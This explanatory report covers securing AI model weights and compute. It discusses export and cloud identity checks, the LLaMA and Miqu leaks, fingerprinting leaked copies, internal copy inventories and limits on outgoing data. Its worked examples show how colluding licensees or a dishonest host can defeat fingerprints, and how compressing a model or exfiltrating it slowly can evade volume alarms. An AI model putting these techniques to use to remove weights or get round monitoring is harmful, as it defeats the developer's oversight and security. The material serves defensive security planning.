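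The November rule makes the bill less urgent but more important as legal support for the rule. WilmerHale observes that BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, and then issued much of the policy without them. A data centre challenging the rule in court could cite that history. The bill might also cover a Chinese company renting chips inside the United States, a case the November rule hardly reaches because no chip leaves the country. That would depend on the bill's wording, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

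Operators and suppliers have begun to set their own terms. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, has announced an assurance framework meant to make the use of computing power more transparent across Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on technology supply chains. Avellar and Grunewald describe it as still under development, so it is not yet evidence that such a system works. Nvidia has reportedly told customers that it will not sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, a threshold that resembles BIS's more-than-half test. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose chip imports and power use, two of the figures an auditor would need to check a provider's account of its idle time.

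### Privacy, split workloads and false identities

Cloud customers may not want a government to know how much computing they buy or when. A sudden rise in a start-up's chip-hours could reveal an unannounced model. Avellar and Grunewald would limit audits to customers in high-risk countries who use more than a set number of chip-hours per quarter. The basic audit also needs only quantities, not the customer's data or code, and the provider already records most of these quantities for billing.

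A monitoring threshold works less well once customers split their work. Some of the experts whom Tang and Tran consulted thought that a sensitive job might run across about ten clusters, so the threshold would have to be ten times lower. That would bring in more universities and ordinary businesses, and linking accounts would require details such as payment sources and login times. Others replied that routine work uses so much less computing than frontier training that most users could stay below even a reduced threshold. This seems right for the largest training runs, but not for dangerous projects that need only a modest amount of computing.

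Splitting work between providers is harder to detect than splitting it between accounts. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of four unconnected providers and have 2,800 chips, while staying below the limit of about 750 at each one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a platform on which providers share information, modelled on the one that US banks use against fraud. Providers may be reluctant to show competitors their customer lists, so they could report to BIS or a neutral auditor instead. The totals would be correct only if all four providers identified the customer in the same way, and a company that rented through four shell companies would appear as four small customers.

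The identity check is therefore crucial, but it is usually superficial. Avellar and Grunewald found that exporters mostly collect documents showing details such as a company's address, incorporation date and declared affiliations. For high-risk cases, they propose also checking beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own the company, and comparing everyone named with US restricted-party lists. Automated services can do much of this, but they miss owners who are absent from their databases. Checking that a customer's business matches its declared use might expose a small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips, but a front company could call itself an AI developer.

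In January 2024 the US government proposed that American cloud providers keep written customer identification programmes, which National Law Review compares to the information banks hold on their clients. A check made when an account opens cannot detect a later sublease or change of ownership, so the provider would need to repeat it and compare the results with logins and payments.

A cloud provider that discovers a false identity can close the account within minutes, whereas an exporter may never recover a smuggled chip. But closing the account will not recover any model weights the customer has already downloaded.

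## LLaMA and Miqu: copies outside the list of licensees

Developers have faced the problem of downloaded weights since at least February 2023, when Meta began giving selected researchers the files of LLaMA, a family of four language models. A week later anyone could download them. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu, which turned out to belong to the French company Mistral. Both models are long out of date, but these cases show how quickly a list of licensees can stop covering everyone who has the weights.

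### Who could have LLaMA

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), dated 24 February, offered access case by case to academics, people affiliated with government and civil society organisations, and industry research laboratories. The four models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Applicants filled in a Google form. According to the instructions in Meta's *LLaMA* code repository, Meta emailed approved applicants a signed link, a web address containing a code that unlocks the download. They pasted the link into a short script from Meta, which downloaded the sizes they chose.

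Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* was personal and non-transferable, and covered only non-commercial research. It prohibited military, nuclear, surveillance and biometric uses. Its copying terms were surprisingly loose. Licensees could reproduce and distribute the software for their own non-commercial research if they included the licence and an attribution notice with each copy. The licence limited copies of the documentation to "a reasonable number" but set no such limit for the software.

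Meta's licence for LLaMA did not require licensees to list their copies, let Meta inspect them or delete them when the licence ended. A researcher could have put LLaMA on 20 laboratory servers without breaking any rule, and Meta's records would still have shown one approved person.

### Seven days later

The Verge Today's *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse* reports that someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on the message board 4chan on 3 March. People downloading a torrent also pass pieces of the file to each other, so it needs no central server. According to CyberScoop, somebody proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's code page. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta appeared to be filing takedown requests.

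Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), said in an interview that the torrent was going to take him more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained a working download link, apparently the one Meta had sent to the leaker. He used it to download the weights from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second. At two bytes per parameter, all four models total about 236 gigabytes, which would take 18 minutes to download at that speed.

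Presser shared the link publicly, and Meta disabled it within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying the files to a Cloudflare storage service that charged nothing for downloads, and updated his download script with the new address. His announcement had more than 140,000 views by the time of the interview, and he assumed thousands of people had obtained the models.

Meta's list of approved researchers could have stayed accurate as a record of approvals, but it never showed who held the model. Some researchers may have received a link and not used it, and others may have shared the files with colleagues. After 3 March, most holders had probably never applied. An auditor who checked that each researcher on the list still had the model would have found nothing wrong. The auditor would have discovered the problem by starting from a copy on a stranger's computer and looking for its holder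 on the list.

Download logs would not have corrected the list either. Everyone who used the leaker's link downloaded from Meta under one researcher's approval, so a log organised by link would have listed all those downloads under that researcher. Downloads through the torrent or from Presser's copy would not have appeared.

In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023), who led the Senate's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and what it had done to track the model's distribution. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use LLaMA on its own machines instead of distributing the model. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat to open-source* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined to comment to the press. A full answer to the first question would have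 given the number of licensees, but only the question about tracking was relevant to how many people had the model.

### What Meta's takedown requests removed

Meta asked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, to remove at least one page. In *Legal issue(s)*, staff member osanseviero announced the request and invited both sides to discuss it in public. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to the code-hosting site GitHub through a contractor, OpSec Online. Meta named Presser's repository, llama-dl, and claimed that all or most of its forks, the copies made by other GitHub users, infringed to the same extent. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

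The figure of 403 repositories is a count of web pages, not of copies of the weights. Presser's repository supplied the script, while the weights were on Cloudflare's servers and on the computers of everyone sharing the torrent. Removing the repositories made LLaMA harder to find but did not delete it from anyone's computer, and the notice came 17 days after the torrent.

Some people who re-hosted LLaMA tried to preserve Meta's rules. One asked visitors to download the 7-billion-parameter model only if Meta had already approved them and they had lost their copy or had trouble converting it, but the page had no mechanism for checking this. In July 2026, Hugging Face still hosted a compressed copy of the largest model, posted by TheBloke as *LLaMA 65B*.

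Meta may have lost interest in pursuing the old copies. In March 2023 it told the press that it would continue its open research releases (Fortune, *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, 2023), and later that year it released Llama 2 under a licence that let most companies use it commercially.

### An anonymous model on Hugging Face

On or about 28 January 2024 a user called Miqu Dev posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*. miqudev's page, *miqu-1-70b*, offered files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. At 16 bits per parameter the model would have filled 140 gigabytes, so these were quantised versions, which store each number less precisely to save space. The largest used about 5.6 bits per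 parameter.

Outsiders did not know for certain whose model Miqu was, but they had several clues. The original description in miqudev's *miqu 70b* specified Mistral's prompt format, the markers that a model expects around a user's question. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist, asked whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Another user, 152334H, converted the largest file back to 16 bits and, in *miqu-1-70b-sf*, gave instructions for running it with Llama 2's tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model. These instructions suggested that Miqu was built on Llama 2.

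These clues were weak because anyone could have trained Llama 2 to use Mistral's prompt format. Similar answers would not have been conclusive either, since a developer can train one model on another's output. Smol AI recorded three competing theories: a leak, a model trained to imitate Mistral Medium, and a modified Llama 2.

The explanation combined the first and third. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had trained that model from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers.

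Mensch proposed an edit to the anonymous poster's page instead of asking Hugging Face to remove Miqu. In *Might consider attribution*, he presented the edit as a suggestion that the poster credit the source. The edit went into the page's history under his name. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Mistral appeared to have no plans to remove the model.

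### Which model, and whose copy

In his statement, Mensch identified the leaked model but did not name the customer or explain how Mistral had traced the leak. The watermark may have differed between customers, or it may have been the same in every copy and shown only that the model was Mistral's. With only a few early-access customers, Mistral could also have found the source by asking them.

| | LLaMA | Miqu |
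|---|---|---|
| Evidence of which model it was | A researcher compared the leaked files with official ones and found that they matched | Prompt format, name and Llama 2 design, then Mensch's confirmation |
| Evidence of whose copy it was | The download link inside the torrent | Undisclosed, though Mensch attributed it to a customer's employee |
| What the developer revealed about the source | Meta would not discuss it | Mistral did not name the employee or the customer |

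The LLaMA match showed clearly which model had leaked. If the match was exact, the two copies had no difference that could have identified the leaker. Presser thought Meta could find the person by comparing the link in the torrent with the links it had sent out. That clue would come from the delivery system, and it was available only because the leaker had apparently included the link by accident. A more careful leaker would have shared only the weights.

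### Giving each licensee a different copy

A developer that wants to trace a leak from the weights alone has to make the copies different before it sends them. Suppose it designs 64 small marks, each either on or off, gives each of 1,000 licensees a random combination, and keeps a list of who received which. When a copy turns up online, the developer reads the marks and compares them with the list. The licensee whose copy leaked should match on all 64, and any other licensee on about 32.

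Compression or further training may damage some marks. If six of them flip, the right licensee still matches on 58. The chance that one particular innocent licensee matches on 58 or more is

**(C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,6)) ÷ 2^64 ≈ 4.5 × 10^−12**

where C(64,k) is the number of ways to choose k marks from 64. Across the other 999 licensees, the chance of any such false match is about one in 220 million.

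Two licensees working together are harder to identify. They can compare their copies, find the roughly 32 marks that differ, and set each of those at random. The leaked copy will then match each of their copies on only about 48 marks, and there is a 4 per cent chance that at least one innocent licensee's copy will match it on as many or more. With 256 marks, that chance falls below one in ten billion, so a developer worried about collusion needs many more marks than it needs to tell honest customers apart.

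### Planting secret replies

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can plant thousands of marks, called fingerprints, in a model. Each fingerprint is a secret question paired with an unusual reply.

1. The owner chooses a question and has the unmarked model rank the possible first words of its reply.
2. The owner skips the most likely words and picks one at random from the few just below them. The model then completes the reply from that word.
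3. The owner trains the model to give this reply to this question, and repeats the process with many other questions.
4. To test a suspect model, the owner asks some of the secret questions and counts the planted replies.

The second step is called Perinucleus sampling because it picks a word from just outside the "nucleus", the group of most likely words. An unmarked model will seldom choose such a word, but the word is plausible enough that planting it does little harm to the model's other answers. Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, without making it noticeably less useful. That was about a hundred times as many as earlier methods could plant. The fingerprints also persisted after supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers.

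The random choice in the second step limits false matches. If the owner picks each word from three candidates, another model trained without knowledge of those picks will match at most a third of them on average. If the picks are also independent, the chance that such a model matches 60 or more out of 100 is less than one in a million. The owner could therefore still recognise a stolen copy after further training had erased 40 of its 100 planted replies.

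The owner can identify the licensee as well as the model by planting a different selection of fingerprints in each copy. Each fingerprint then works like one of the on-off marks above. Having thousands available helps against collusion and lets the owner retire a secret question after asking it on a suspicious website, since the site's operator may recognise it next time.

However, further training by someone who doesn't know about the marks is a fairly mild test. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and other colleagues attacked ten recent fingerprinting methods as a dishonest host might, and defeated all ten while keeping the models useful. A strong match is still hard to explain unless the model was copied, but the lack of a match is weak evidence that it wasn't.

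### Comparing the files directly

A host can filter what its model says, but this protection disappears if the developer obtains the file. The developer can then look for marks in the weights themselves. For example, it could raise or lower a million parameters by a tiny amount in a secret pattern, using a different pattern for each licensee. Write the pattern as a series of +1s and −1s, and the size of each change as ε. The developer subtracts the original weights from the recovered ones and calculates, for each licensee,

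**score = average of [(recovered weight − original weight) × pattern] ÷ ε**

The right licensee should score about 1 and everyone else about 0. Compression adds a rounding error to every parameter, but much of it cancels in the average. If the typical error is 50 times ε and behaves like random noise, the scores will vary by about

**50 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.05**

and the right licensee is still 20 times that distance from the others. Miqu leaked in 2-, 4- and 5-bit versions, so a developer should test its marks at each level of compression it expects. The comparison also assumes that the parameters are still in their original order. A thief can rearrange parts of many models without changing their answers, and the developer would have to undo this before calculating the scores.

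Even a perfect match shows only which licensee's version got out, not who was responsible. An employee of the licensee may have leaked it, as Mensch said of Miqu, or an intruder may have stolen it. The developer could also be responsible, because it had every licensee's version before sending them out. It can make its evidence more convincing by depositing the patterns with an independent party before delivery and having that party run the test.

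### What a developer can still do after a leak

| Target | Available action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The licensee's access | Cancel links and accounts, and stop future deliveries | Files already downloaded still work |
| Hosted copies | Send takedown notices to each site | Torrents and copies that users post again |
| The person responsible | End the licence and sue | The weights are still public |
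| Models built from the leaked one | Search for marks and matching weights | Altered versions that nobody recognises |
| Private copies | Ask known holders to delete theirs | An unknown number of copies with unknown holders |

A developer can cancel access quickly; Meta shut off the link within two hours. Cancelling is useful even after the files are public, because the same licensee might otherwise receive the next model. The developer should first save the leaked files and its delivery logs, since a takedown could remove evidence it needs to find the source.

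Legal action works best against the licensee. Any breach of the LLaMA licence ended it automatically, and the licensee had to cover Meta's losses from claims arising out of a violation. People who found the torrent had not gone through Meta's application process. Under the licence, using the software counted as agreeing to its terms, but Meta's GitHub notice relied on copyright. Whether copyright protects weights is contested, because a training process, rather than a person, produces them.

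Altered models make even the public copies hard to count. *miqu 1 103b GGUF* describes *miqu-1-103b*, which was made by stacking three overlapping blocks of Miqu's 80 layers (successive stages of calculation). The new model has 120 layers and a different file size, so a search for files identical to Miqu would miss it. In August 2026 Hugging Face still hosted it, with its source credited as a "leaked model".

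A developer can never confirm that it has found every private copy, because someone may have the file on a disconnected drive. An accurate inventory would list the known copies, record the date of the leak and mark the number of other holders as unknown. If the model has dangerous abilities, the developer should plan as if people it never approved can use them.

### How developers share weights now

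Meta still collected names for its later Llama models, but for a different purpose. Users had to accept a licence, and on Hugging Face they also had to share contact details with Meta. According to Meta's *Getting the models*, each emailed link expired after 24 hours or five downloads. That would have limited how many people could use a leaked link like the one Presser found, though one download is enough to start a torrent.

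Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, from 2025, allows redistribution on certain terms, so people can lawfully have copies without appearing on any list at Meta. The remaining restrictions depend on who is using the model and why. For example, the Llama 2 licence required companies to make a separate agreement with Meta if their products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released.

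Under Meta's guidance on some later Llama models, an employee who lives in the European Union may use them for a company based elsewhere, but not for personal projects. The same copy on one laptop can therefore be authorised for work and unauthorised for personal use, a difference that counting copies would not show.

Other developers share weights privately with paying customers. Mistral has let businesses run its models on their own premises, according to *Mistral AI*, a profile by the investment firm Contrary Research. These customers hold the weights, as the early-access customer did before Miqu leaked, and a single employee may be able to copy them. It makes sense for developers to mark each copy individually and to use a contract that limits the number of copies, gives the developer a right to inspect them and requires their deletion when the arrangement ends.

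A developer can avoid most of this by keeping the weights on its own or a cloud partner's machines and sending customers only the model's outputs.

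## Custody of weights inside an AI developer

An AI developer has to copy its weights even if it never shares them with anyone else. OpenAI explains in a post on secure infrastructure that weights are files that a developer must decrypt and deploy before anyone can use them, both on the servers that handle customer requests and on the research machines that train new models. Many of those machines belong to cloud companies. RAND, a US research organisation, warns in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief can get around otherwise comprehensive security if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. The developer therefore needs a list of every copy and a way to check that the list is complete.

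### What counts as a copy

For an inventory, a copy is any set of files from which someone could run the model. Several kinds are easy to overlook:

| Kind of copy | What it is | Why people overlook it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The weights as saved partway through training | Training software saves them automatically, often by the dozen |
| Compressed version | The same model with less precise numbers | It has a different size and checksum from the original |
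| Split files | One copy divided among several disks or machines | No single file looks like a whole model |
| Backup | A spare for recovery after a fault | A backup job may copy a whole disk, whatever is on it |
| Cache | A temporary copy that helps a model load faster | Nobody asked for it |
| Serving copy | Weights loaded on the machines that answer users | The number rises and falls with demand |
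| Partner's copy | Weights on a cloud company's machines | The partner's staff look after the building and the disks |

A checkpoint from late in training may work almost as well as the finished model, so it needs the same protection. When a model's weights are split across files, a manifest should list the files that make up one complete copy. The inventory should also include incomplete sets. Some large models consist of many "experts", only a few of which process any given word, and RAND cautions that a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

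Serving copies change too quickly to list by hand. The developer can instead register the group of servers, set a maximum number of copies, and have the loading software log each start and stop.

Large collections of files sometimes end up in the wrong place by accident. RAND cites a 2023 report that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data.

Suppose a hypothetical developer has a model, M, with a trillion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, its weights take up 2 terabytes. The team that tests M for dangerous abilities wants a compressed 4-bit version, which takes up 500 gigabytes. Its inventory entry might look like this:

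| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Copy number | W-0417 |
| Model | M, 4-bit version |
| Parent | M, final checkpoint, copy W-0388 |
| File hashes | One for each of 50 files, and one for the manifest |
| Location | Test cluster, servers 11 to 14 |
| Owner | Head of the testing team, by name |
| Encryption key | K-0417, held in the key management system |
| Purpose | Safety tests before release |
| Approved by | Two people, by name |
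| Created | 2 March |
| Delete by | 30 April |
| Deletion confirmed | (blank until someone has checked) |

A hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same value. Someone searching the network for M's hashes would miss W-0417, because compression changes the contents of every file and therefore its hash. With the parent field, the searcher can look up the hashes of every version made from M. Encryption also changes a file's hash, so the inventory should record the hashes of both the encrypted and decrypted files.

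The inventory entry names the key but doesn't contain it, because a thief who found an inventory with the keys in it could open every copy listed. Each copy should also have its own key, so that the developer can destroy one key without making the other copies unreadable.

An inventory like this suits weights because they are files. It would not work for the research methods behind a model, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's knowledge.

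### From request to deletion

Copy W-0417 would go through seven steps:

1. **Request.** An engineer on the testing team signs in with a physical security key and states the purpose, destination and deletion date.
2. **Second approval.** Someone outside the team checks whether the tests need a new copy or could use an existing one. RAND recommends that several people approve each full copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.
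3. **Time-limited credentials.** The system gives the engineer a login that works for four hours, reads only from the approved source and writes only to the four test servers.
4. **Transfer.** The files travel in encrypted form. At 1 gigabyte a second, the 500 gigabytes take a little over eight minutes.
5. **Log entry.** The storage system records the request number, account, device, source, destination, start and finish times, and number of bytes.
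6. **Hash check.** Software on the test servers computes the hashes and compares them with the approved version. The inventory entry then becomes active.
7. **Confirmed deletion.** On 30 April the system deletes the files and destroys key K-0417. A second person searches the servers, their backups and their temporary folders for the recorded hashes before entering the date.

Destroying the key makes any forgotten encrypted backup of W-0417 unreadable as well. This works only if nobody has saved the key or a decrypted version, and someone may have saved either one in a place that the search in the last step does not cover.

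The second approval helps most when the two people are hard to deceive at the same time. If an attacker had an independent 5 per cent chance of taking over each account, the attacker would get both once in 400 attempts on average. A single convincing email sent to the whole team could make getting both considerably more likely. An approver who reports to the requester may also feel unable to refuse. Supermicro's compliance staff allegedly came under similar pressure from senior colleagues.

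The log has to withstand tampering by an insider. RAND recommends a system that accepts new entries but does not allow edits. The developer can also put the hash of each entry into the next one, so that changing or removing an old entry breaks the chain. An administrator with full control could recalculate the whole chain, but if the developer sends the latest hash to an outside party every day, comparing the hashes would reveal the change.

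### Comparing four lists

The developer can check its controls by comparing four lists: the people allowed to use the weights, the accounts that can access them, the accounts that accessed them, and the copies found in a search. The lists need to cover the same period, because permissions change as people join, leave and move between teams.

| Mismatch | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| An account can reach the weights, but no entitled person is behind it | A former employee, a change of job, or an automated account without an owner |
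| An account read the weights without having permission | Someone removed the permission afterwards, or the account got around the permission system |
| A search finds a copy that no logged read explains | A gap in the log, or a copy made from another copy |
| An account read the whole model, but the search finds no new copy | Someone loaded the model for ordinary use, or the copy is in a place that nobody searched |

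An entitled person without an account is harmless, like the unused part of an export licence.

Suppose the developer of M makes this comparison on 1 July, covering the previous three months:

| List | Number | Who or what is on it |
|---|---|---|
| People entitled | 40 | Current staff |
| Accounts able to read M | 47 | 40 staff accounts, 6 automated accounts with named owners, and 1 account of an engineer who left on 31 March |
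| Accounts that did read M | 29 | 24 staff accounts, 4 automated accounts and the former engineer's account |
| Complete copies found | 13 | 12 that are in the inventory and 1 backup that is not |

The company had closed the engineer's email and laptop accounts when she left, but not her separate login for the storage system. According to the log, her account read 3.4 terabytes from the main store on 9 April. The unlisted backup dates from the same day, holds 2 terabytes and has the same hashes as M's final checkpoint.

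The two mismatches probably have the same cause. Before leaving, the engineer had scheduled a backup job under her account, and it kept running after she left. That explains 2 terabytes of the reading but leaves 1.4 terabytes unexplained. The job's records show that its first attempt failed after 1.4 terabytes and it then started again from the beginning. The investigators look in the backup server's temporary folder and find the abandoned files, which contain 70 per cent of M. They missed these files in their first search because they looked only for complete copies.

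The number of bytes was the most useful clue. Counting the known copies cannot reveal a new one, but making a new one requires someone to read the files. If the storage system logs every read, the developer can calculate

**data read − data used for listed copies and ordinary loading = unexplained reading**

In this case, the investigators initially could not explain 3.4 terabytes of reading, but the backup and temporary files they found accounted for all of it. The method fails if someone copies the weights from a machine that has already loaded them, because the storage system records only the loading. The developer then has to rely on the logs of that machine and its network.

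### Closing the case

An honest mistake still leaves work to do, because anyone who obtained the engineer's saved login could have used it for three months.

1. **Preserve the logs.** The investigators copy the storage, sign-in and network logs to a place where the teams involved cannot edit them. They do this first because many systems delete logs automatically after a month or two.
2. **Revoke the account.** They also cancel its saved logins and end any open sessions, since changing a password does not always disconnect someone who is already signed in.
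3. **Replace the keys.** The developer re-encrypts its copies under new keys. This protects the files it still holds, but a thief who took an old file and its old key can still open it.
4. **Delete or register the copies.** The backup may be worth keeping, in which case it needs an owner, its own key and a review date. The partial copy has no use, so the developer records its hashes and deletes it.
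5. **Investigate transfers.** The investigators check who has read either set of files since 9 April, where each sign-in came from and how much data left the backup server.
6. **Look for the same fault elsewhere.** Other former employees may have live storage accounts, and other scheduled jobs may be making copies.

The investigators should also talk to the engineer's former colleagues. RAND cites a US Defense Department report that found that in almost 40 per cent of cases where courts convicted employees of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

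If complete logs show that only the backup job used the account and that nobody read the backup, the developer can close the case as an unlisted copy with no sign of theft. If the April network logs have already expired, the developer can close the account and delete the files, but it cannot tell whether anyone took a copy in April. It should record this gap so that an investigator who later finds M on a stranger's server knows where to look first. If the logs show hundreds of gigabytes going to an unknown address, the developer should assume that someone has the weights.

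### RAND's recommendations

RAND based its 2024 recommendations on the literature and on interviews with about 30 experts, including government security specialists and senior security staff at leading AI companies. They describe five security levels, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it:

| Level | Intended protection | Main measures for copies and access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Basic precautions | Encrypt the weights and log which account reached them and when |
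| SL2 | Good industry practice throughout, but no defence against insiders | Keep weights on servers and off laptops, make logs uneditable, and search for copies that break the rules or prevent people from making them |
| SL3 | Likely to stop criminal groups and insiders | Keep weights in a few centrally managed places, stop staff from making extra copies, and give users only interfaces that make copying hard |
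| SL4 | Likely to stop most ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolate stored weights, and use hardware to limit outgoing data and protect the logs |
| SL5 | Could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights on a completely isolated network, except those serving users, and supervise everyone who enters |

RAND accepts that a developer at SL2 may have several untracked copies, as long as each meets the security rules. A full inventory therefore becomes realistic only at SL3, where staff can no longer make copies freely. At SL2, M's developer might have passed despite an unlisted backup, but the former engineer's account would still have broken the rule about removing old permissions.

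At SL3, RAND recommends that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights. Up to 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own code on them through a system that limits how much data comes out. If all 40 people entitled to use M could also copy it, that would be twice the recommended maximum for copying.

Most researchers do not need to copy the weights or read them directly. A developer can let them send text to the model and receive its answers, or use approved functions for further training. The security team has to examine these functions closely. If a function returns one weight per call, a user could rebuild the model by calling it a trillion times. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives users full access to the weights, so the strictest rules would force some researchers to change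 their tools.

Some of the experts insisted that a developer could not secure its weights without cutting the number of authorised people to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some argued that SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others argued that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

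RAND's later guidance is more explicit about keeping an inventory. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) offers security advice for AI systems of all kinds, and RAND's accompanying list of controls includes a central inventory of production models, regular backups in secure locations, and hashes to verify that nobody has altered the weights. These measures are sensible, but an inventory limited to production models would leave out checkpoints, test versions and probably the unlisted backup of M.

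### Using file size to slow a thief

A developer can limit how fast data leaves, as the 2025 terms required of validated data centres. At 10 gigabytes a day, M's weights would take

**1 trillion parameters × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes**

**2,000 GB ÷ 10 GB a day = 200 days**

A thief can shorten this by compressing the model first:

| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights at 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 200 days |
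| All the weights at 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 100 days |
| All the weights at 4 bits | 500 GB | 50 days |
| A quarter of the weights at 4 bits | 125 GB | 12.5 days |

RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will take a 4-bit version, because it still performs reasonably well. Someone might notice the computing power used to compress M inside the secure system, but a thief could avoid this by taking the testing team's compressed copy. To allow for other shortcuts, RAND would treat the effective size of the weights as no more than a tenth of their size in memory. For M this means 200 gigabytes, which a thief could remove in 20 days. To have a full 200 days to catch the thief, the developer would have to lower the limit to 1 gigabyte a day.

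Ordinary traffic makes a slow theft harder to see. Suppose M sends its users 10 billion tokens (pieces of words) a day. At about 4 bytes each, this comes to 40 gigabytes. If the daily total typically varies by 5 gigabytes, an extra 10 gigabytes on one day is unusual but not alarming. It becomes much clearer over several days, because the thief's data keep adding up while the random variation partly cancels out. After n days the excess, measured in standard deviations, is

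**10n ÷ (5 × √n) = 2√n**

An alarm set at five standard deviations would go off on the seventh day, after 70 gigabytes had left. If the thief took only 1 gigabyte a day, the excess after n days would be √n ÷ 5 standard deviations, and the thief could take the whole 4-bit version in 500 days without setting off the alarm. By then M might be out of date. The calculation assumes that ordinary traffic stays level, but a growing product's traffic could hide a theft more easily.

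The developer can avoid some of this by setting a separate limit for each person. RAND suggests allowing each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one researcher would need almost 42 years to remove the 4-bit version of M. But RAND's example of a maximum number of accounts is 50, and together they could remove 600 gigabytes a year, more than the entire 4-bit version. An attacker who controlled the account management system might be able to use all 50. RAND also gives the example of limiting total output each year to less than 1 per cent of the weights' size. This is much stricter and would allow all users of M together less than 20 gigabytes a year.

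RAND reports that its experts debated these limits heatedly, with some considering them extremely useful and easy to work under, and others considering them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. How well the limits work depends partly on the size of the model. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so someone could copy it out in less than ten hours under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day. RAND acknowledges that the approach may stop working if models that small become dangerous.

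Limits on network traffic also don't stop someone from copying weights to a portable drive, which can easily hold 2 terabytes. RAND therefore recommends regular searches for unauthorised devices at SL3 and a ban on devices near the weights at SL4. Approved transfers to a new data centre are far larger than any sensible daily limit, so they need their own route. The developer can open that route for one destination and the exact number of bytes in the approved request, then close it.

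### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they do

Anthropic described its controls in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections called ASL-3. An employee who needs access to weights must sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic counts more than 100 security controls in total. It calls its limits on the volume of outgoing data "preliminary" and expects to lower them until an attacker would find it very difficult to remove a model before being detected.

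For unreleased weights, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor login, approval by several people and detailed logs. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes an earlier version of the security system in more detail. The company's research network blocked outgoing traffic except to approved addresses, a policy also described in a later Futurism article. OpenAI still names controls on outgoing data among its main defences.

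| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A second person, for each request | Several people, for access to stored weights |
| Expiry | Automatic | After a set period for sensitive resources (2024) |
| Outgoing data | Limits on volume | Limits on destination |
| Partners | Must have equivalent controls, including audit logs and approval of access | No access without OpenAI's direct approval |

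A developer could use both kinds of limit on outgoing data, because they protect against different thefts. A list of approved destinations should stop a thief from sending even a small file to a private server, but it might not stop the thief from sending 2 terabytes to a compromised account at an approved destination. A limit on volume would slow that large transfer but might miss the small file.

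In October 2023 OpenAI said it gave unreleased weights only to Microsoft, according to VentureBeat. It now works with foreign governments through its OpenAI for Countries programme, and says no person or organisation will get access to its models without its direct approval. OpenAI would still need each partner's storage and backup logs to know how many copies existed.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also excludes some insiders. The standard covers threats from employees who have no access to systems that process the weights and cannot request it. It does not cover those who have access or can request it for a limited time, whom Anthropic calls "sophisticated" insiders, although the company says it is working on better protection against them. A dishonest engineer with the access in the worked example would be a sophisticated insider. The second approval and the logs might still catch such a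 person, but Anthropic does not claim that they will.

Both companies allow exceptions to their rules. Anthropic plans to reduce "exceptions and bypasses", and OpenAI wrote in 2024 that research sometimes required exceptions, for which other controls compensated. An auditor comparing the four lists should ask for these exceptions first, because an exempt account may not appear on the ordinary list of permissions.

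Outsiders have checked parts of these systems. Anthropic holds certificates under the international security standard ISO 27001 and has passed a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, in which an independent accountant tests whether a company's chosen controls worked over a period. It says earlier outside audits improved the design of its ASL-3 controls. OpenAI also cites SOC 2 evaluations, and before its 2024 post it had a security consultancy try to break into its research network. These checks are better evidence than a policy document, but none requires the auditor to search for unlisted copies of weights. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that no existing standard quite fitted the problem and that it was considering which ones to adapt.

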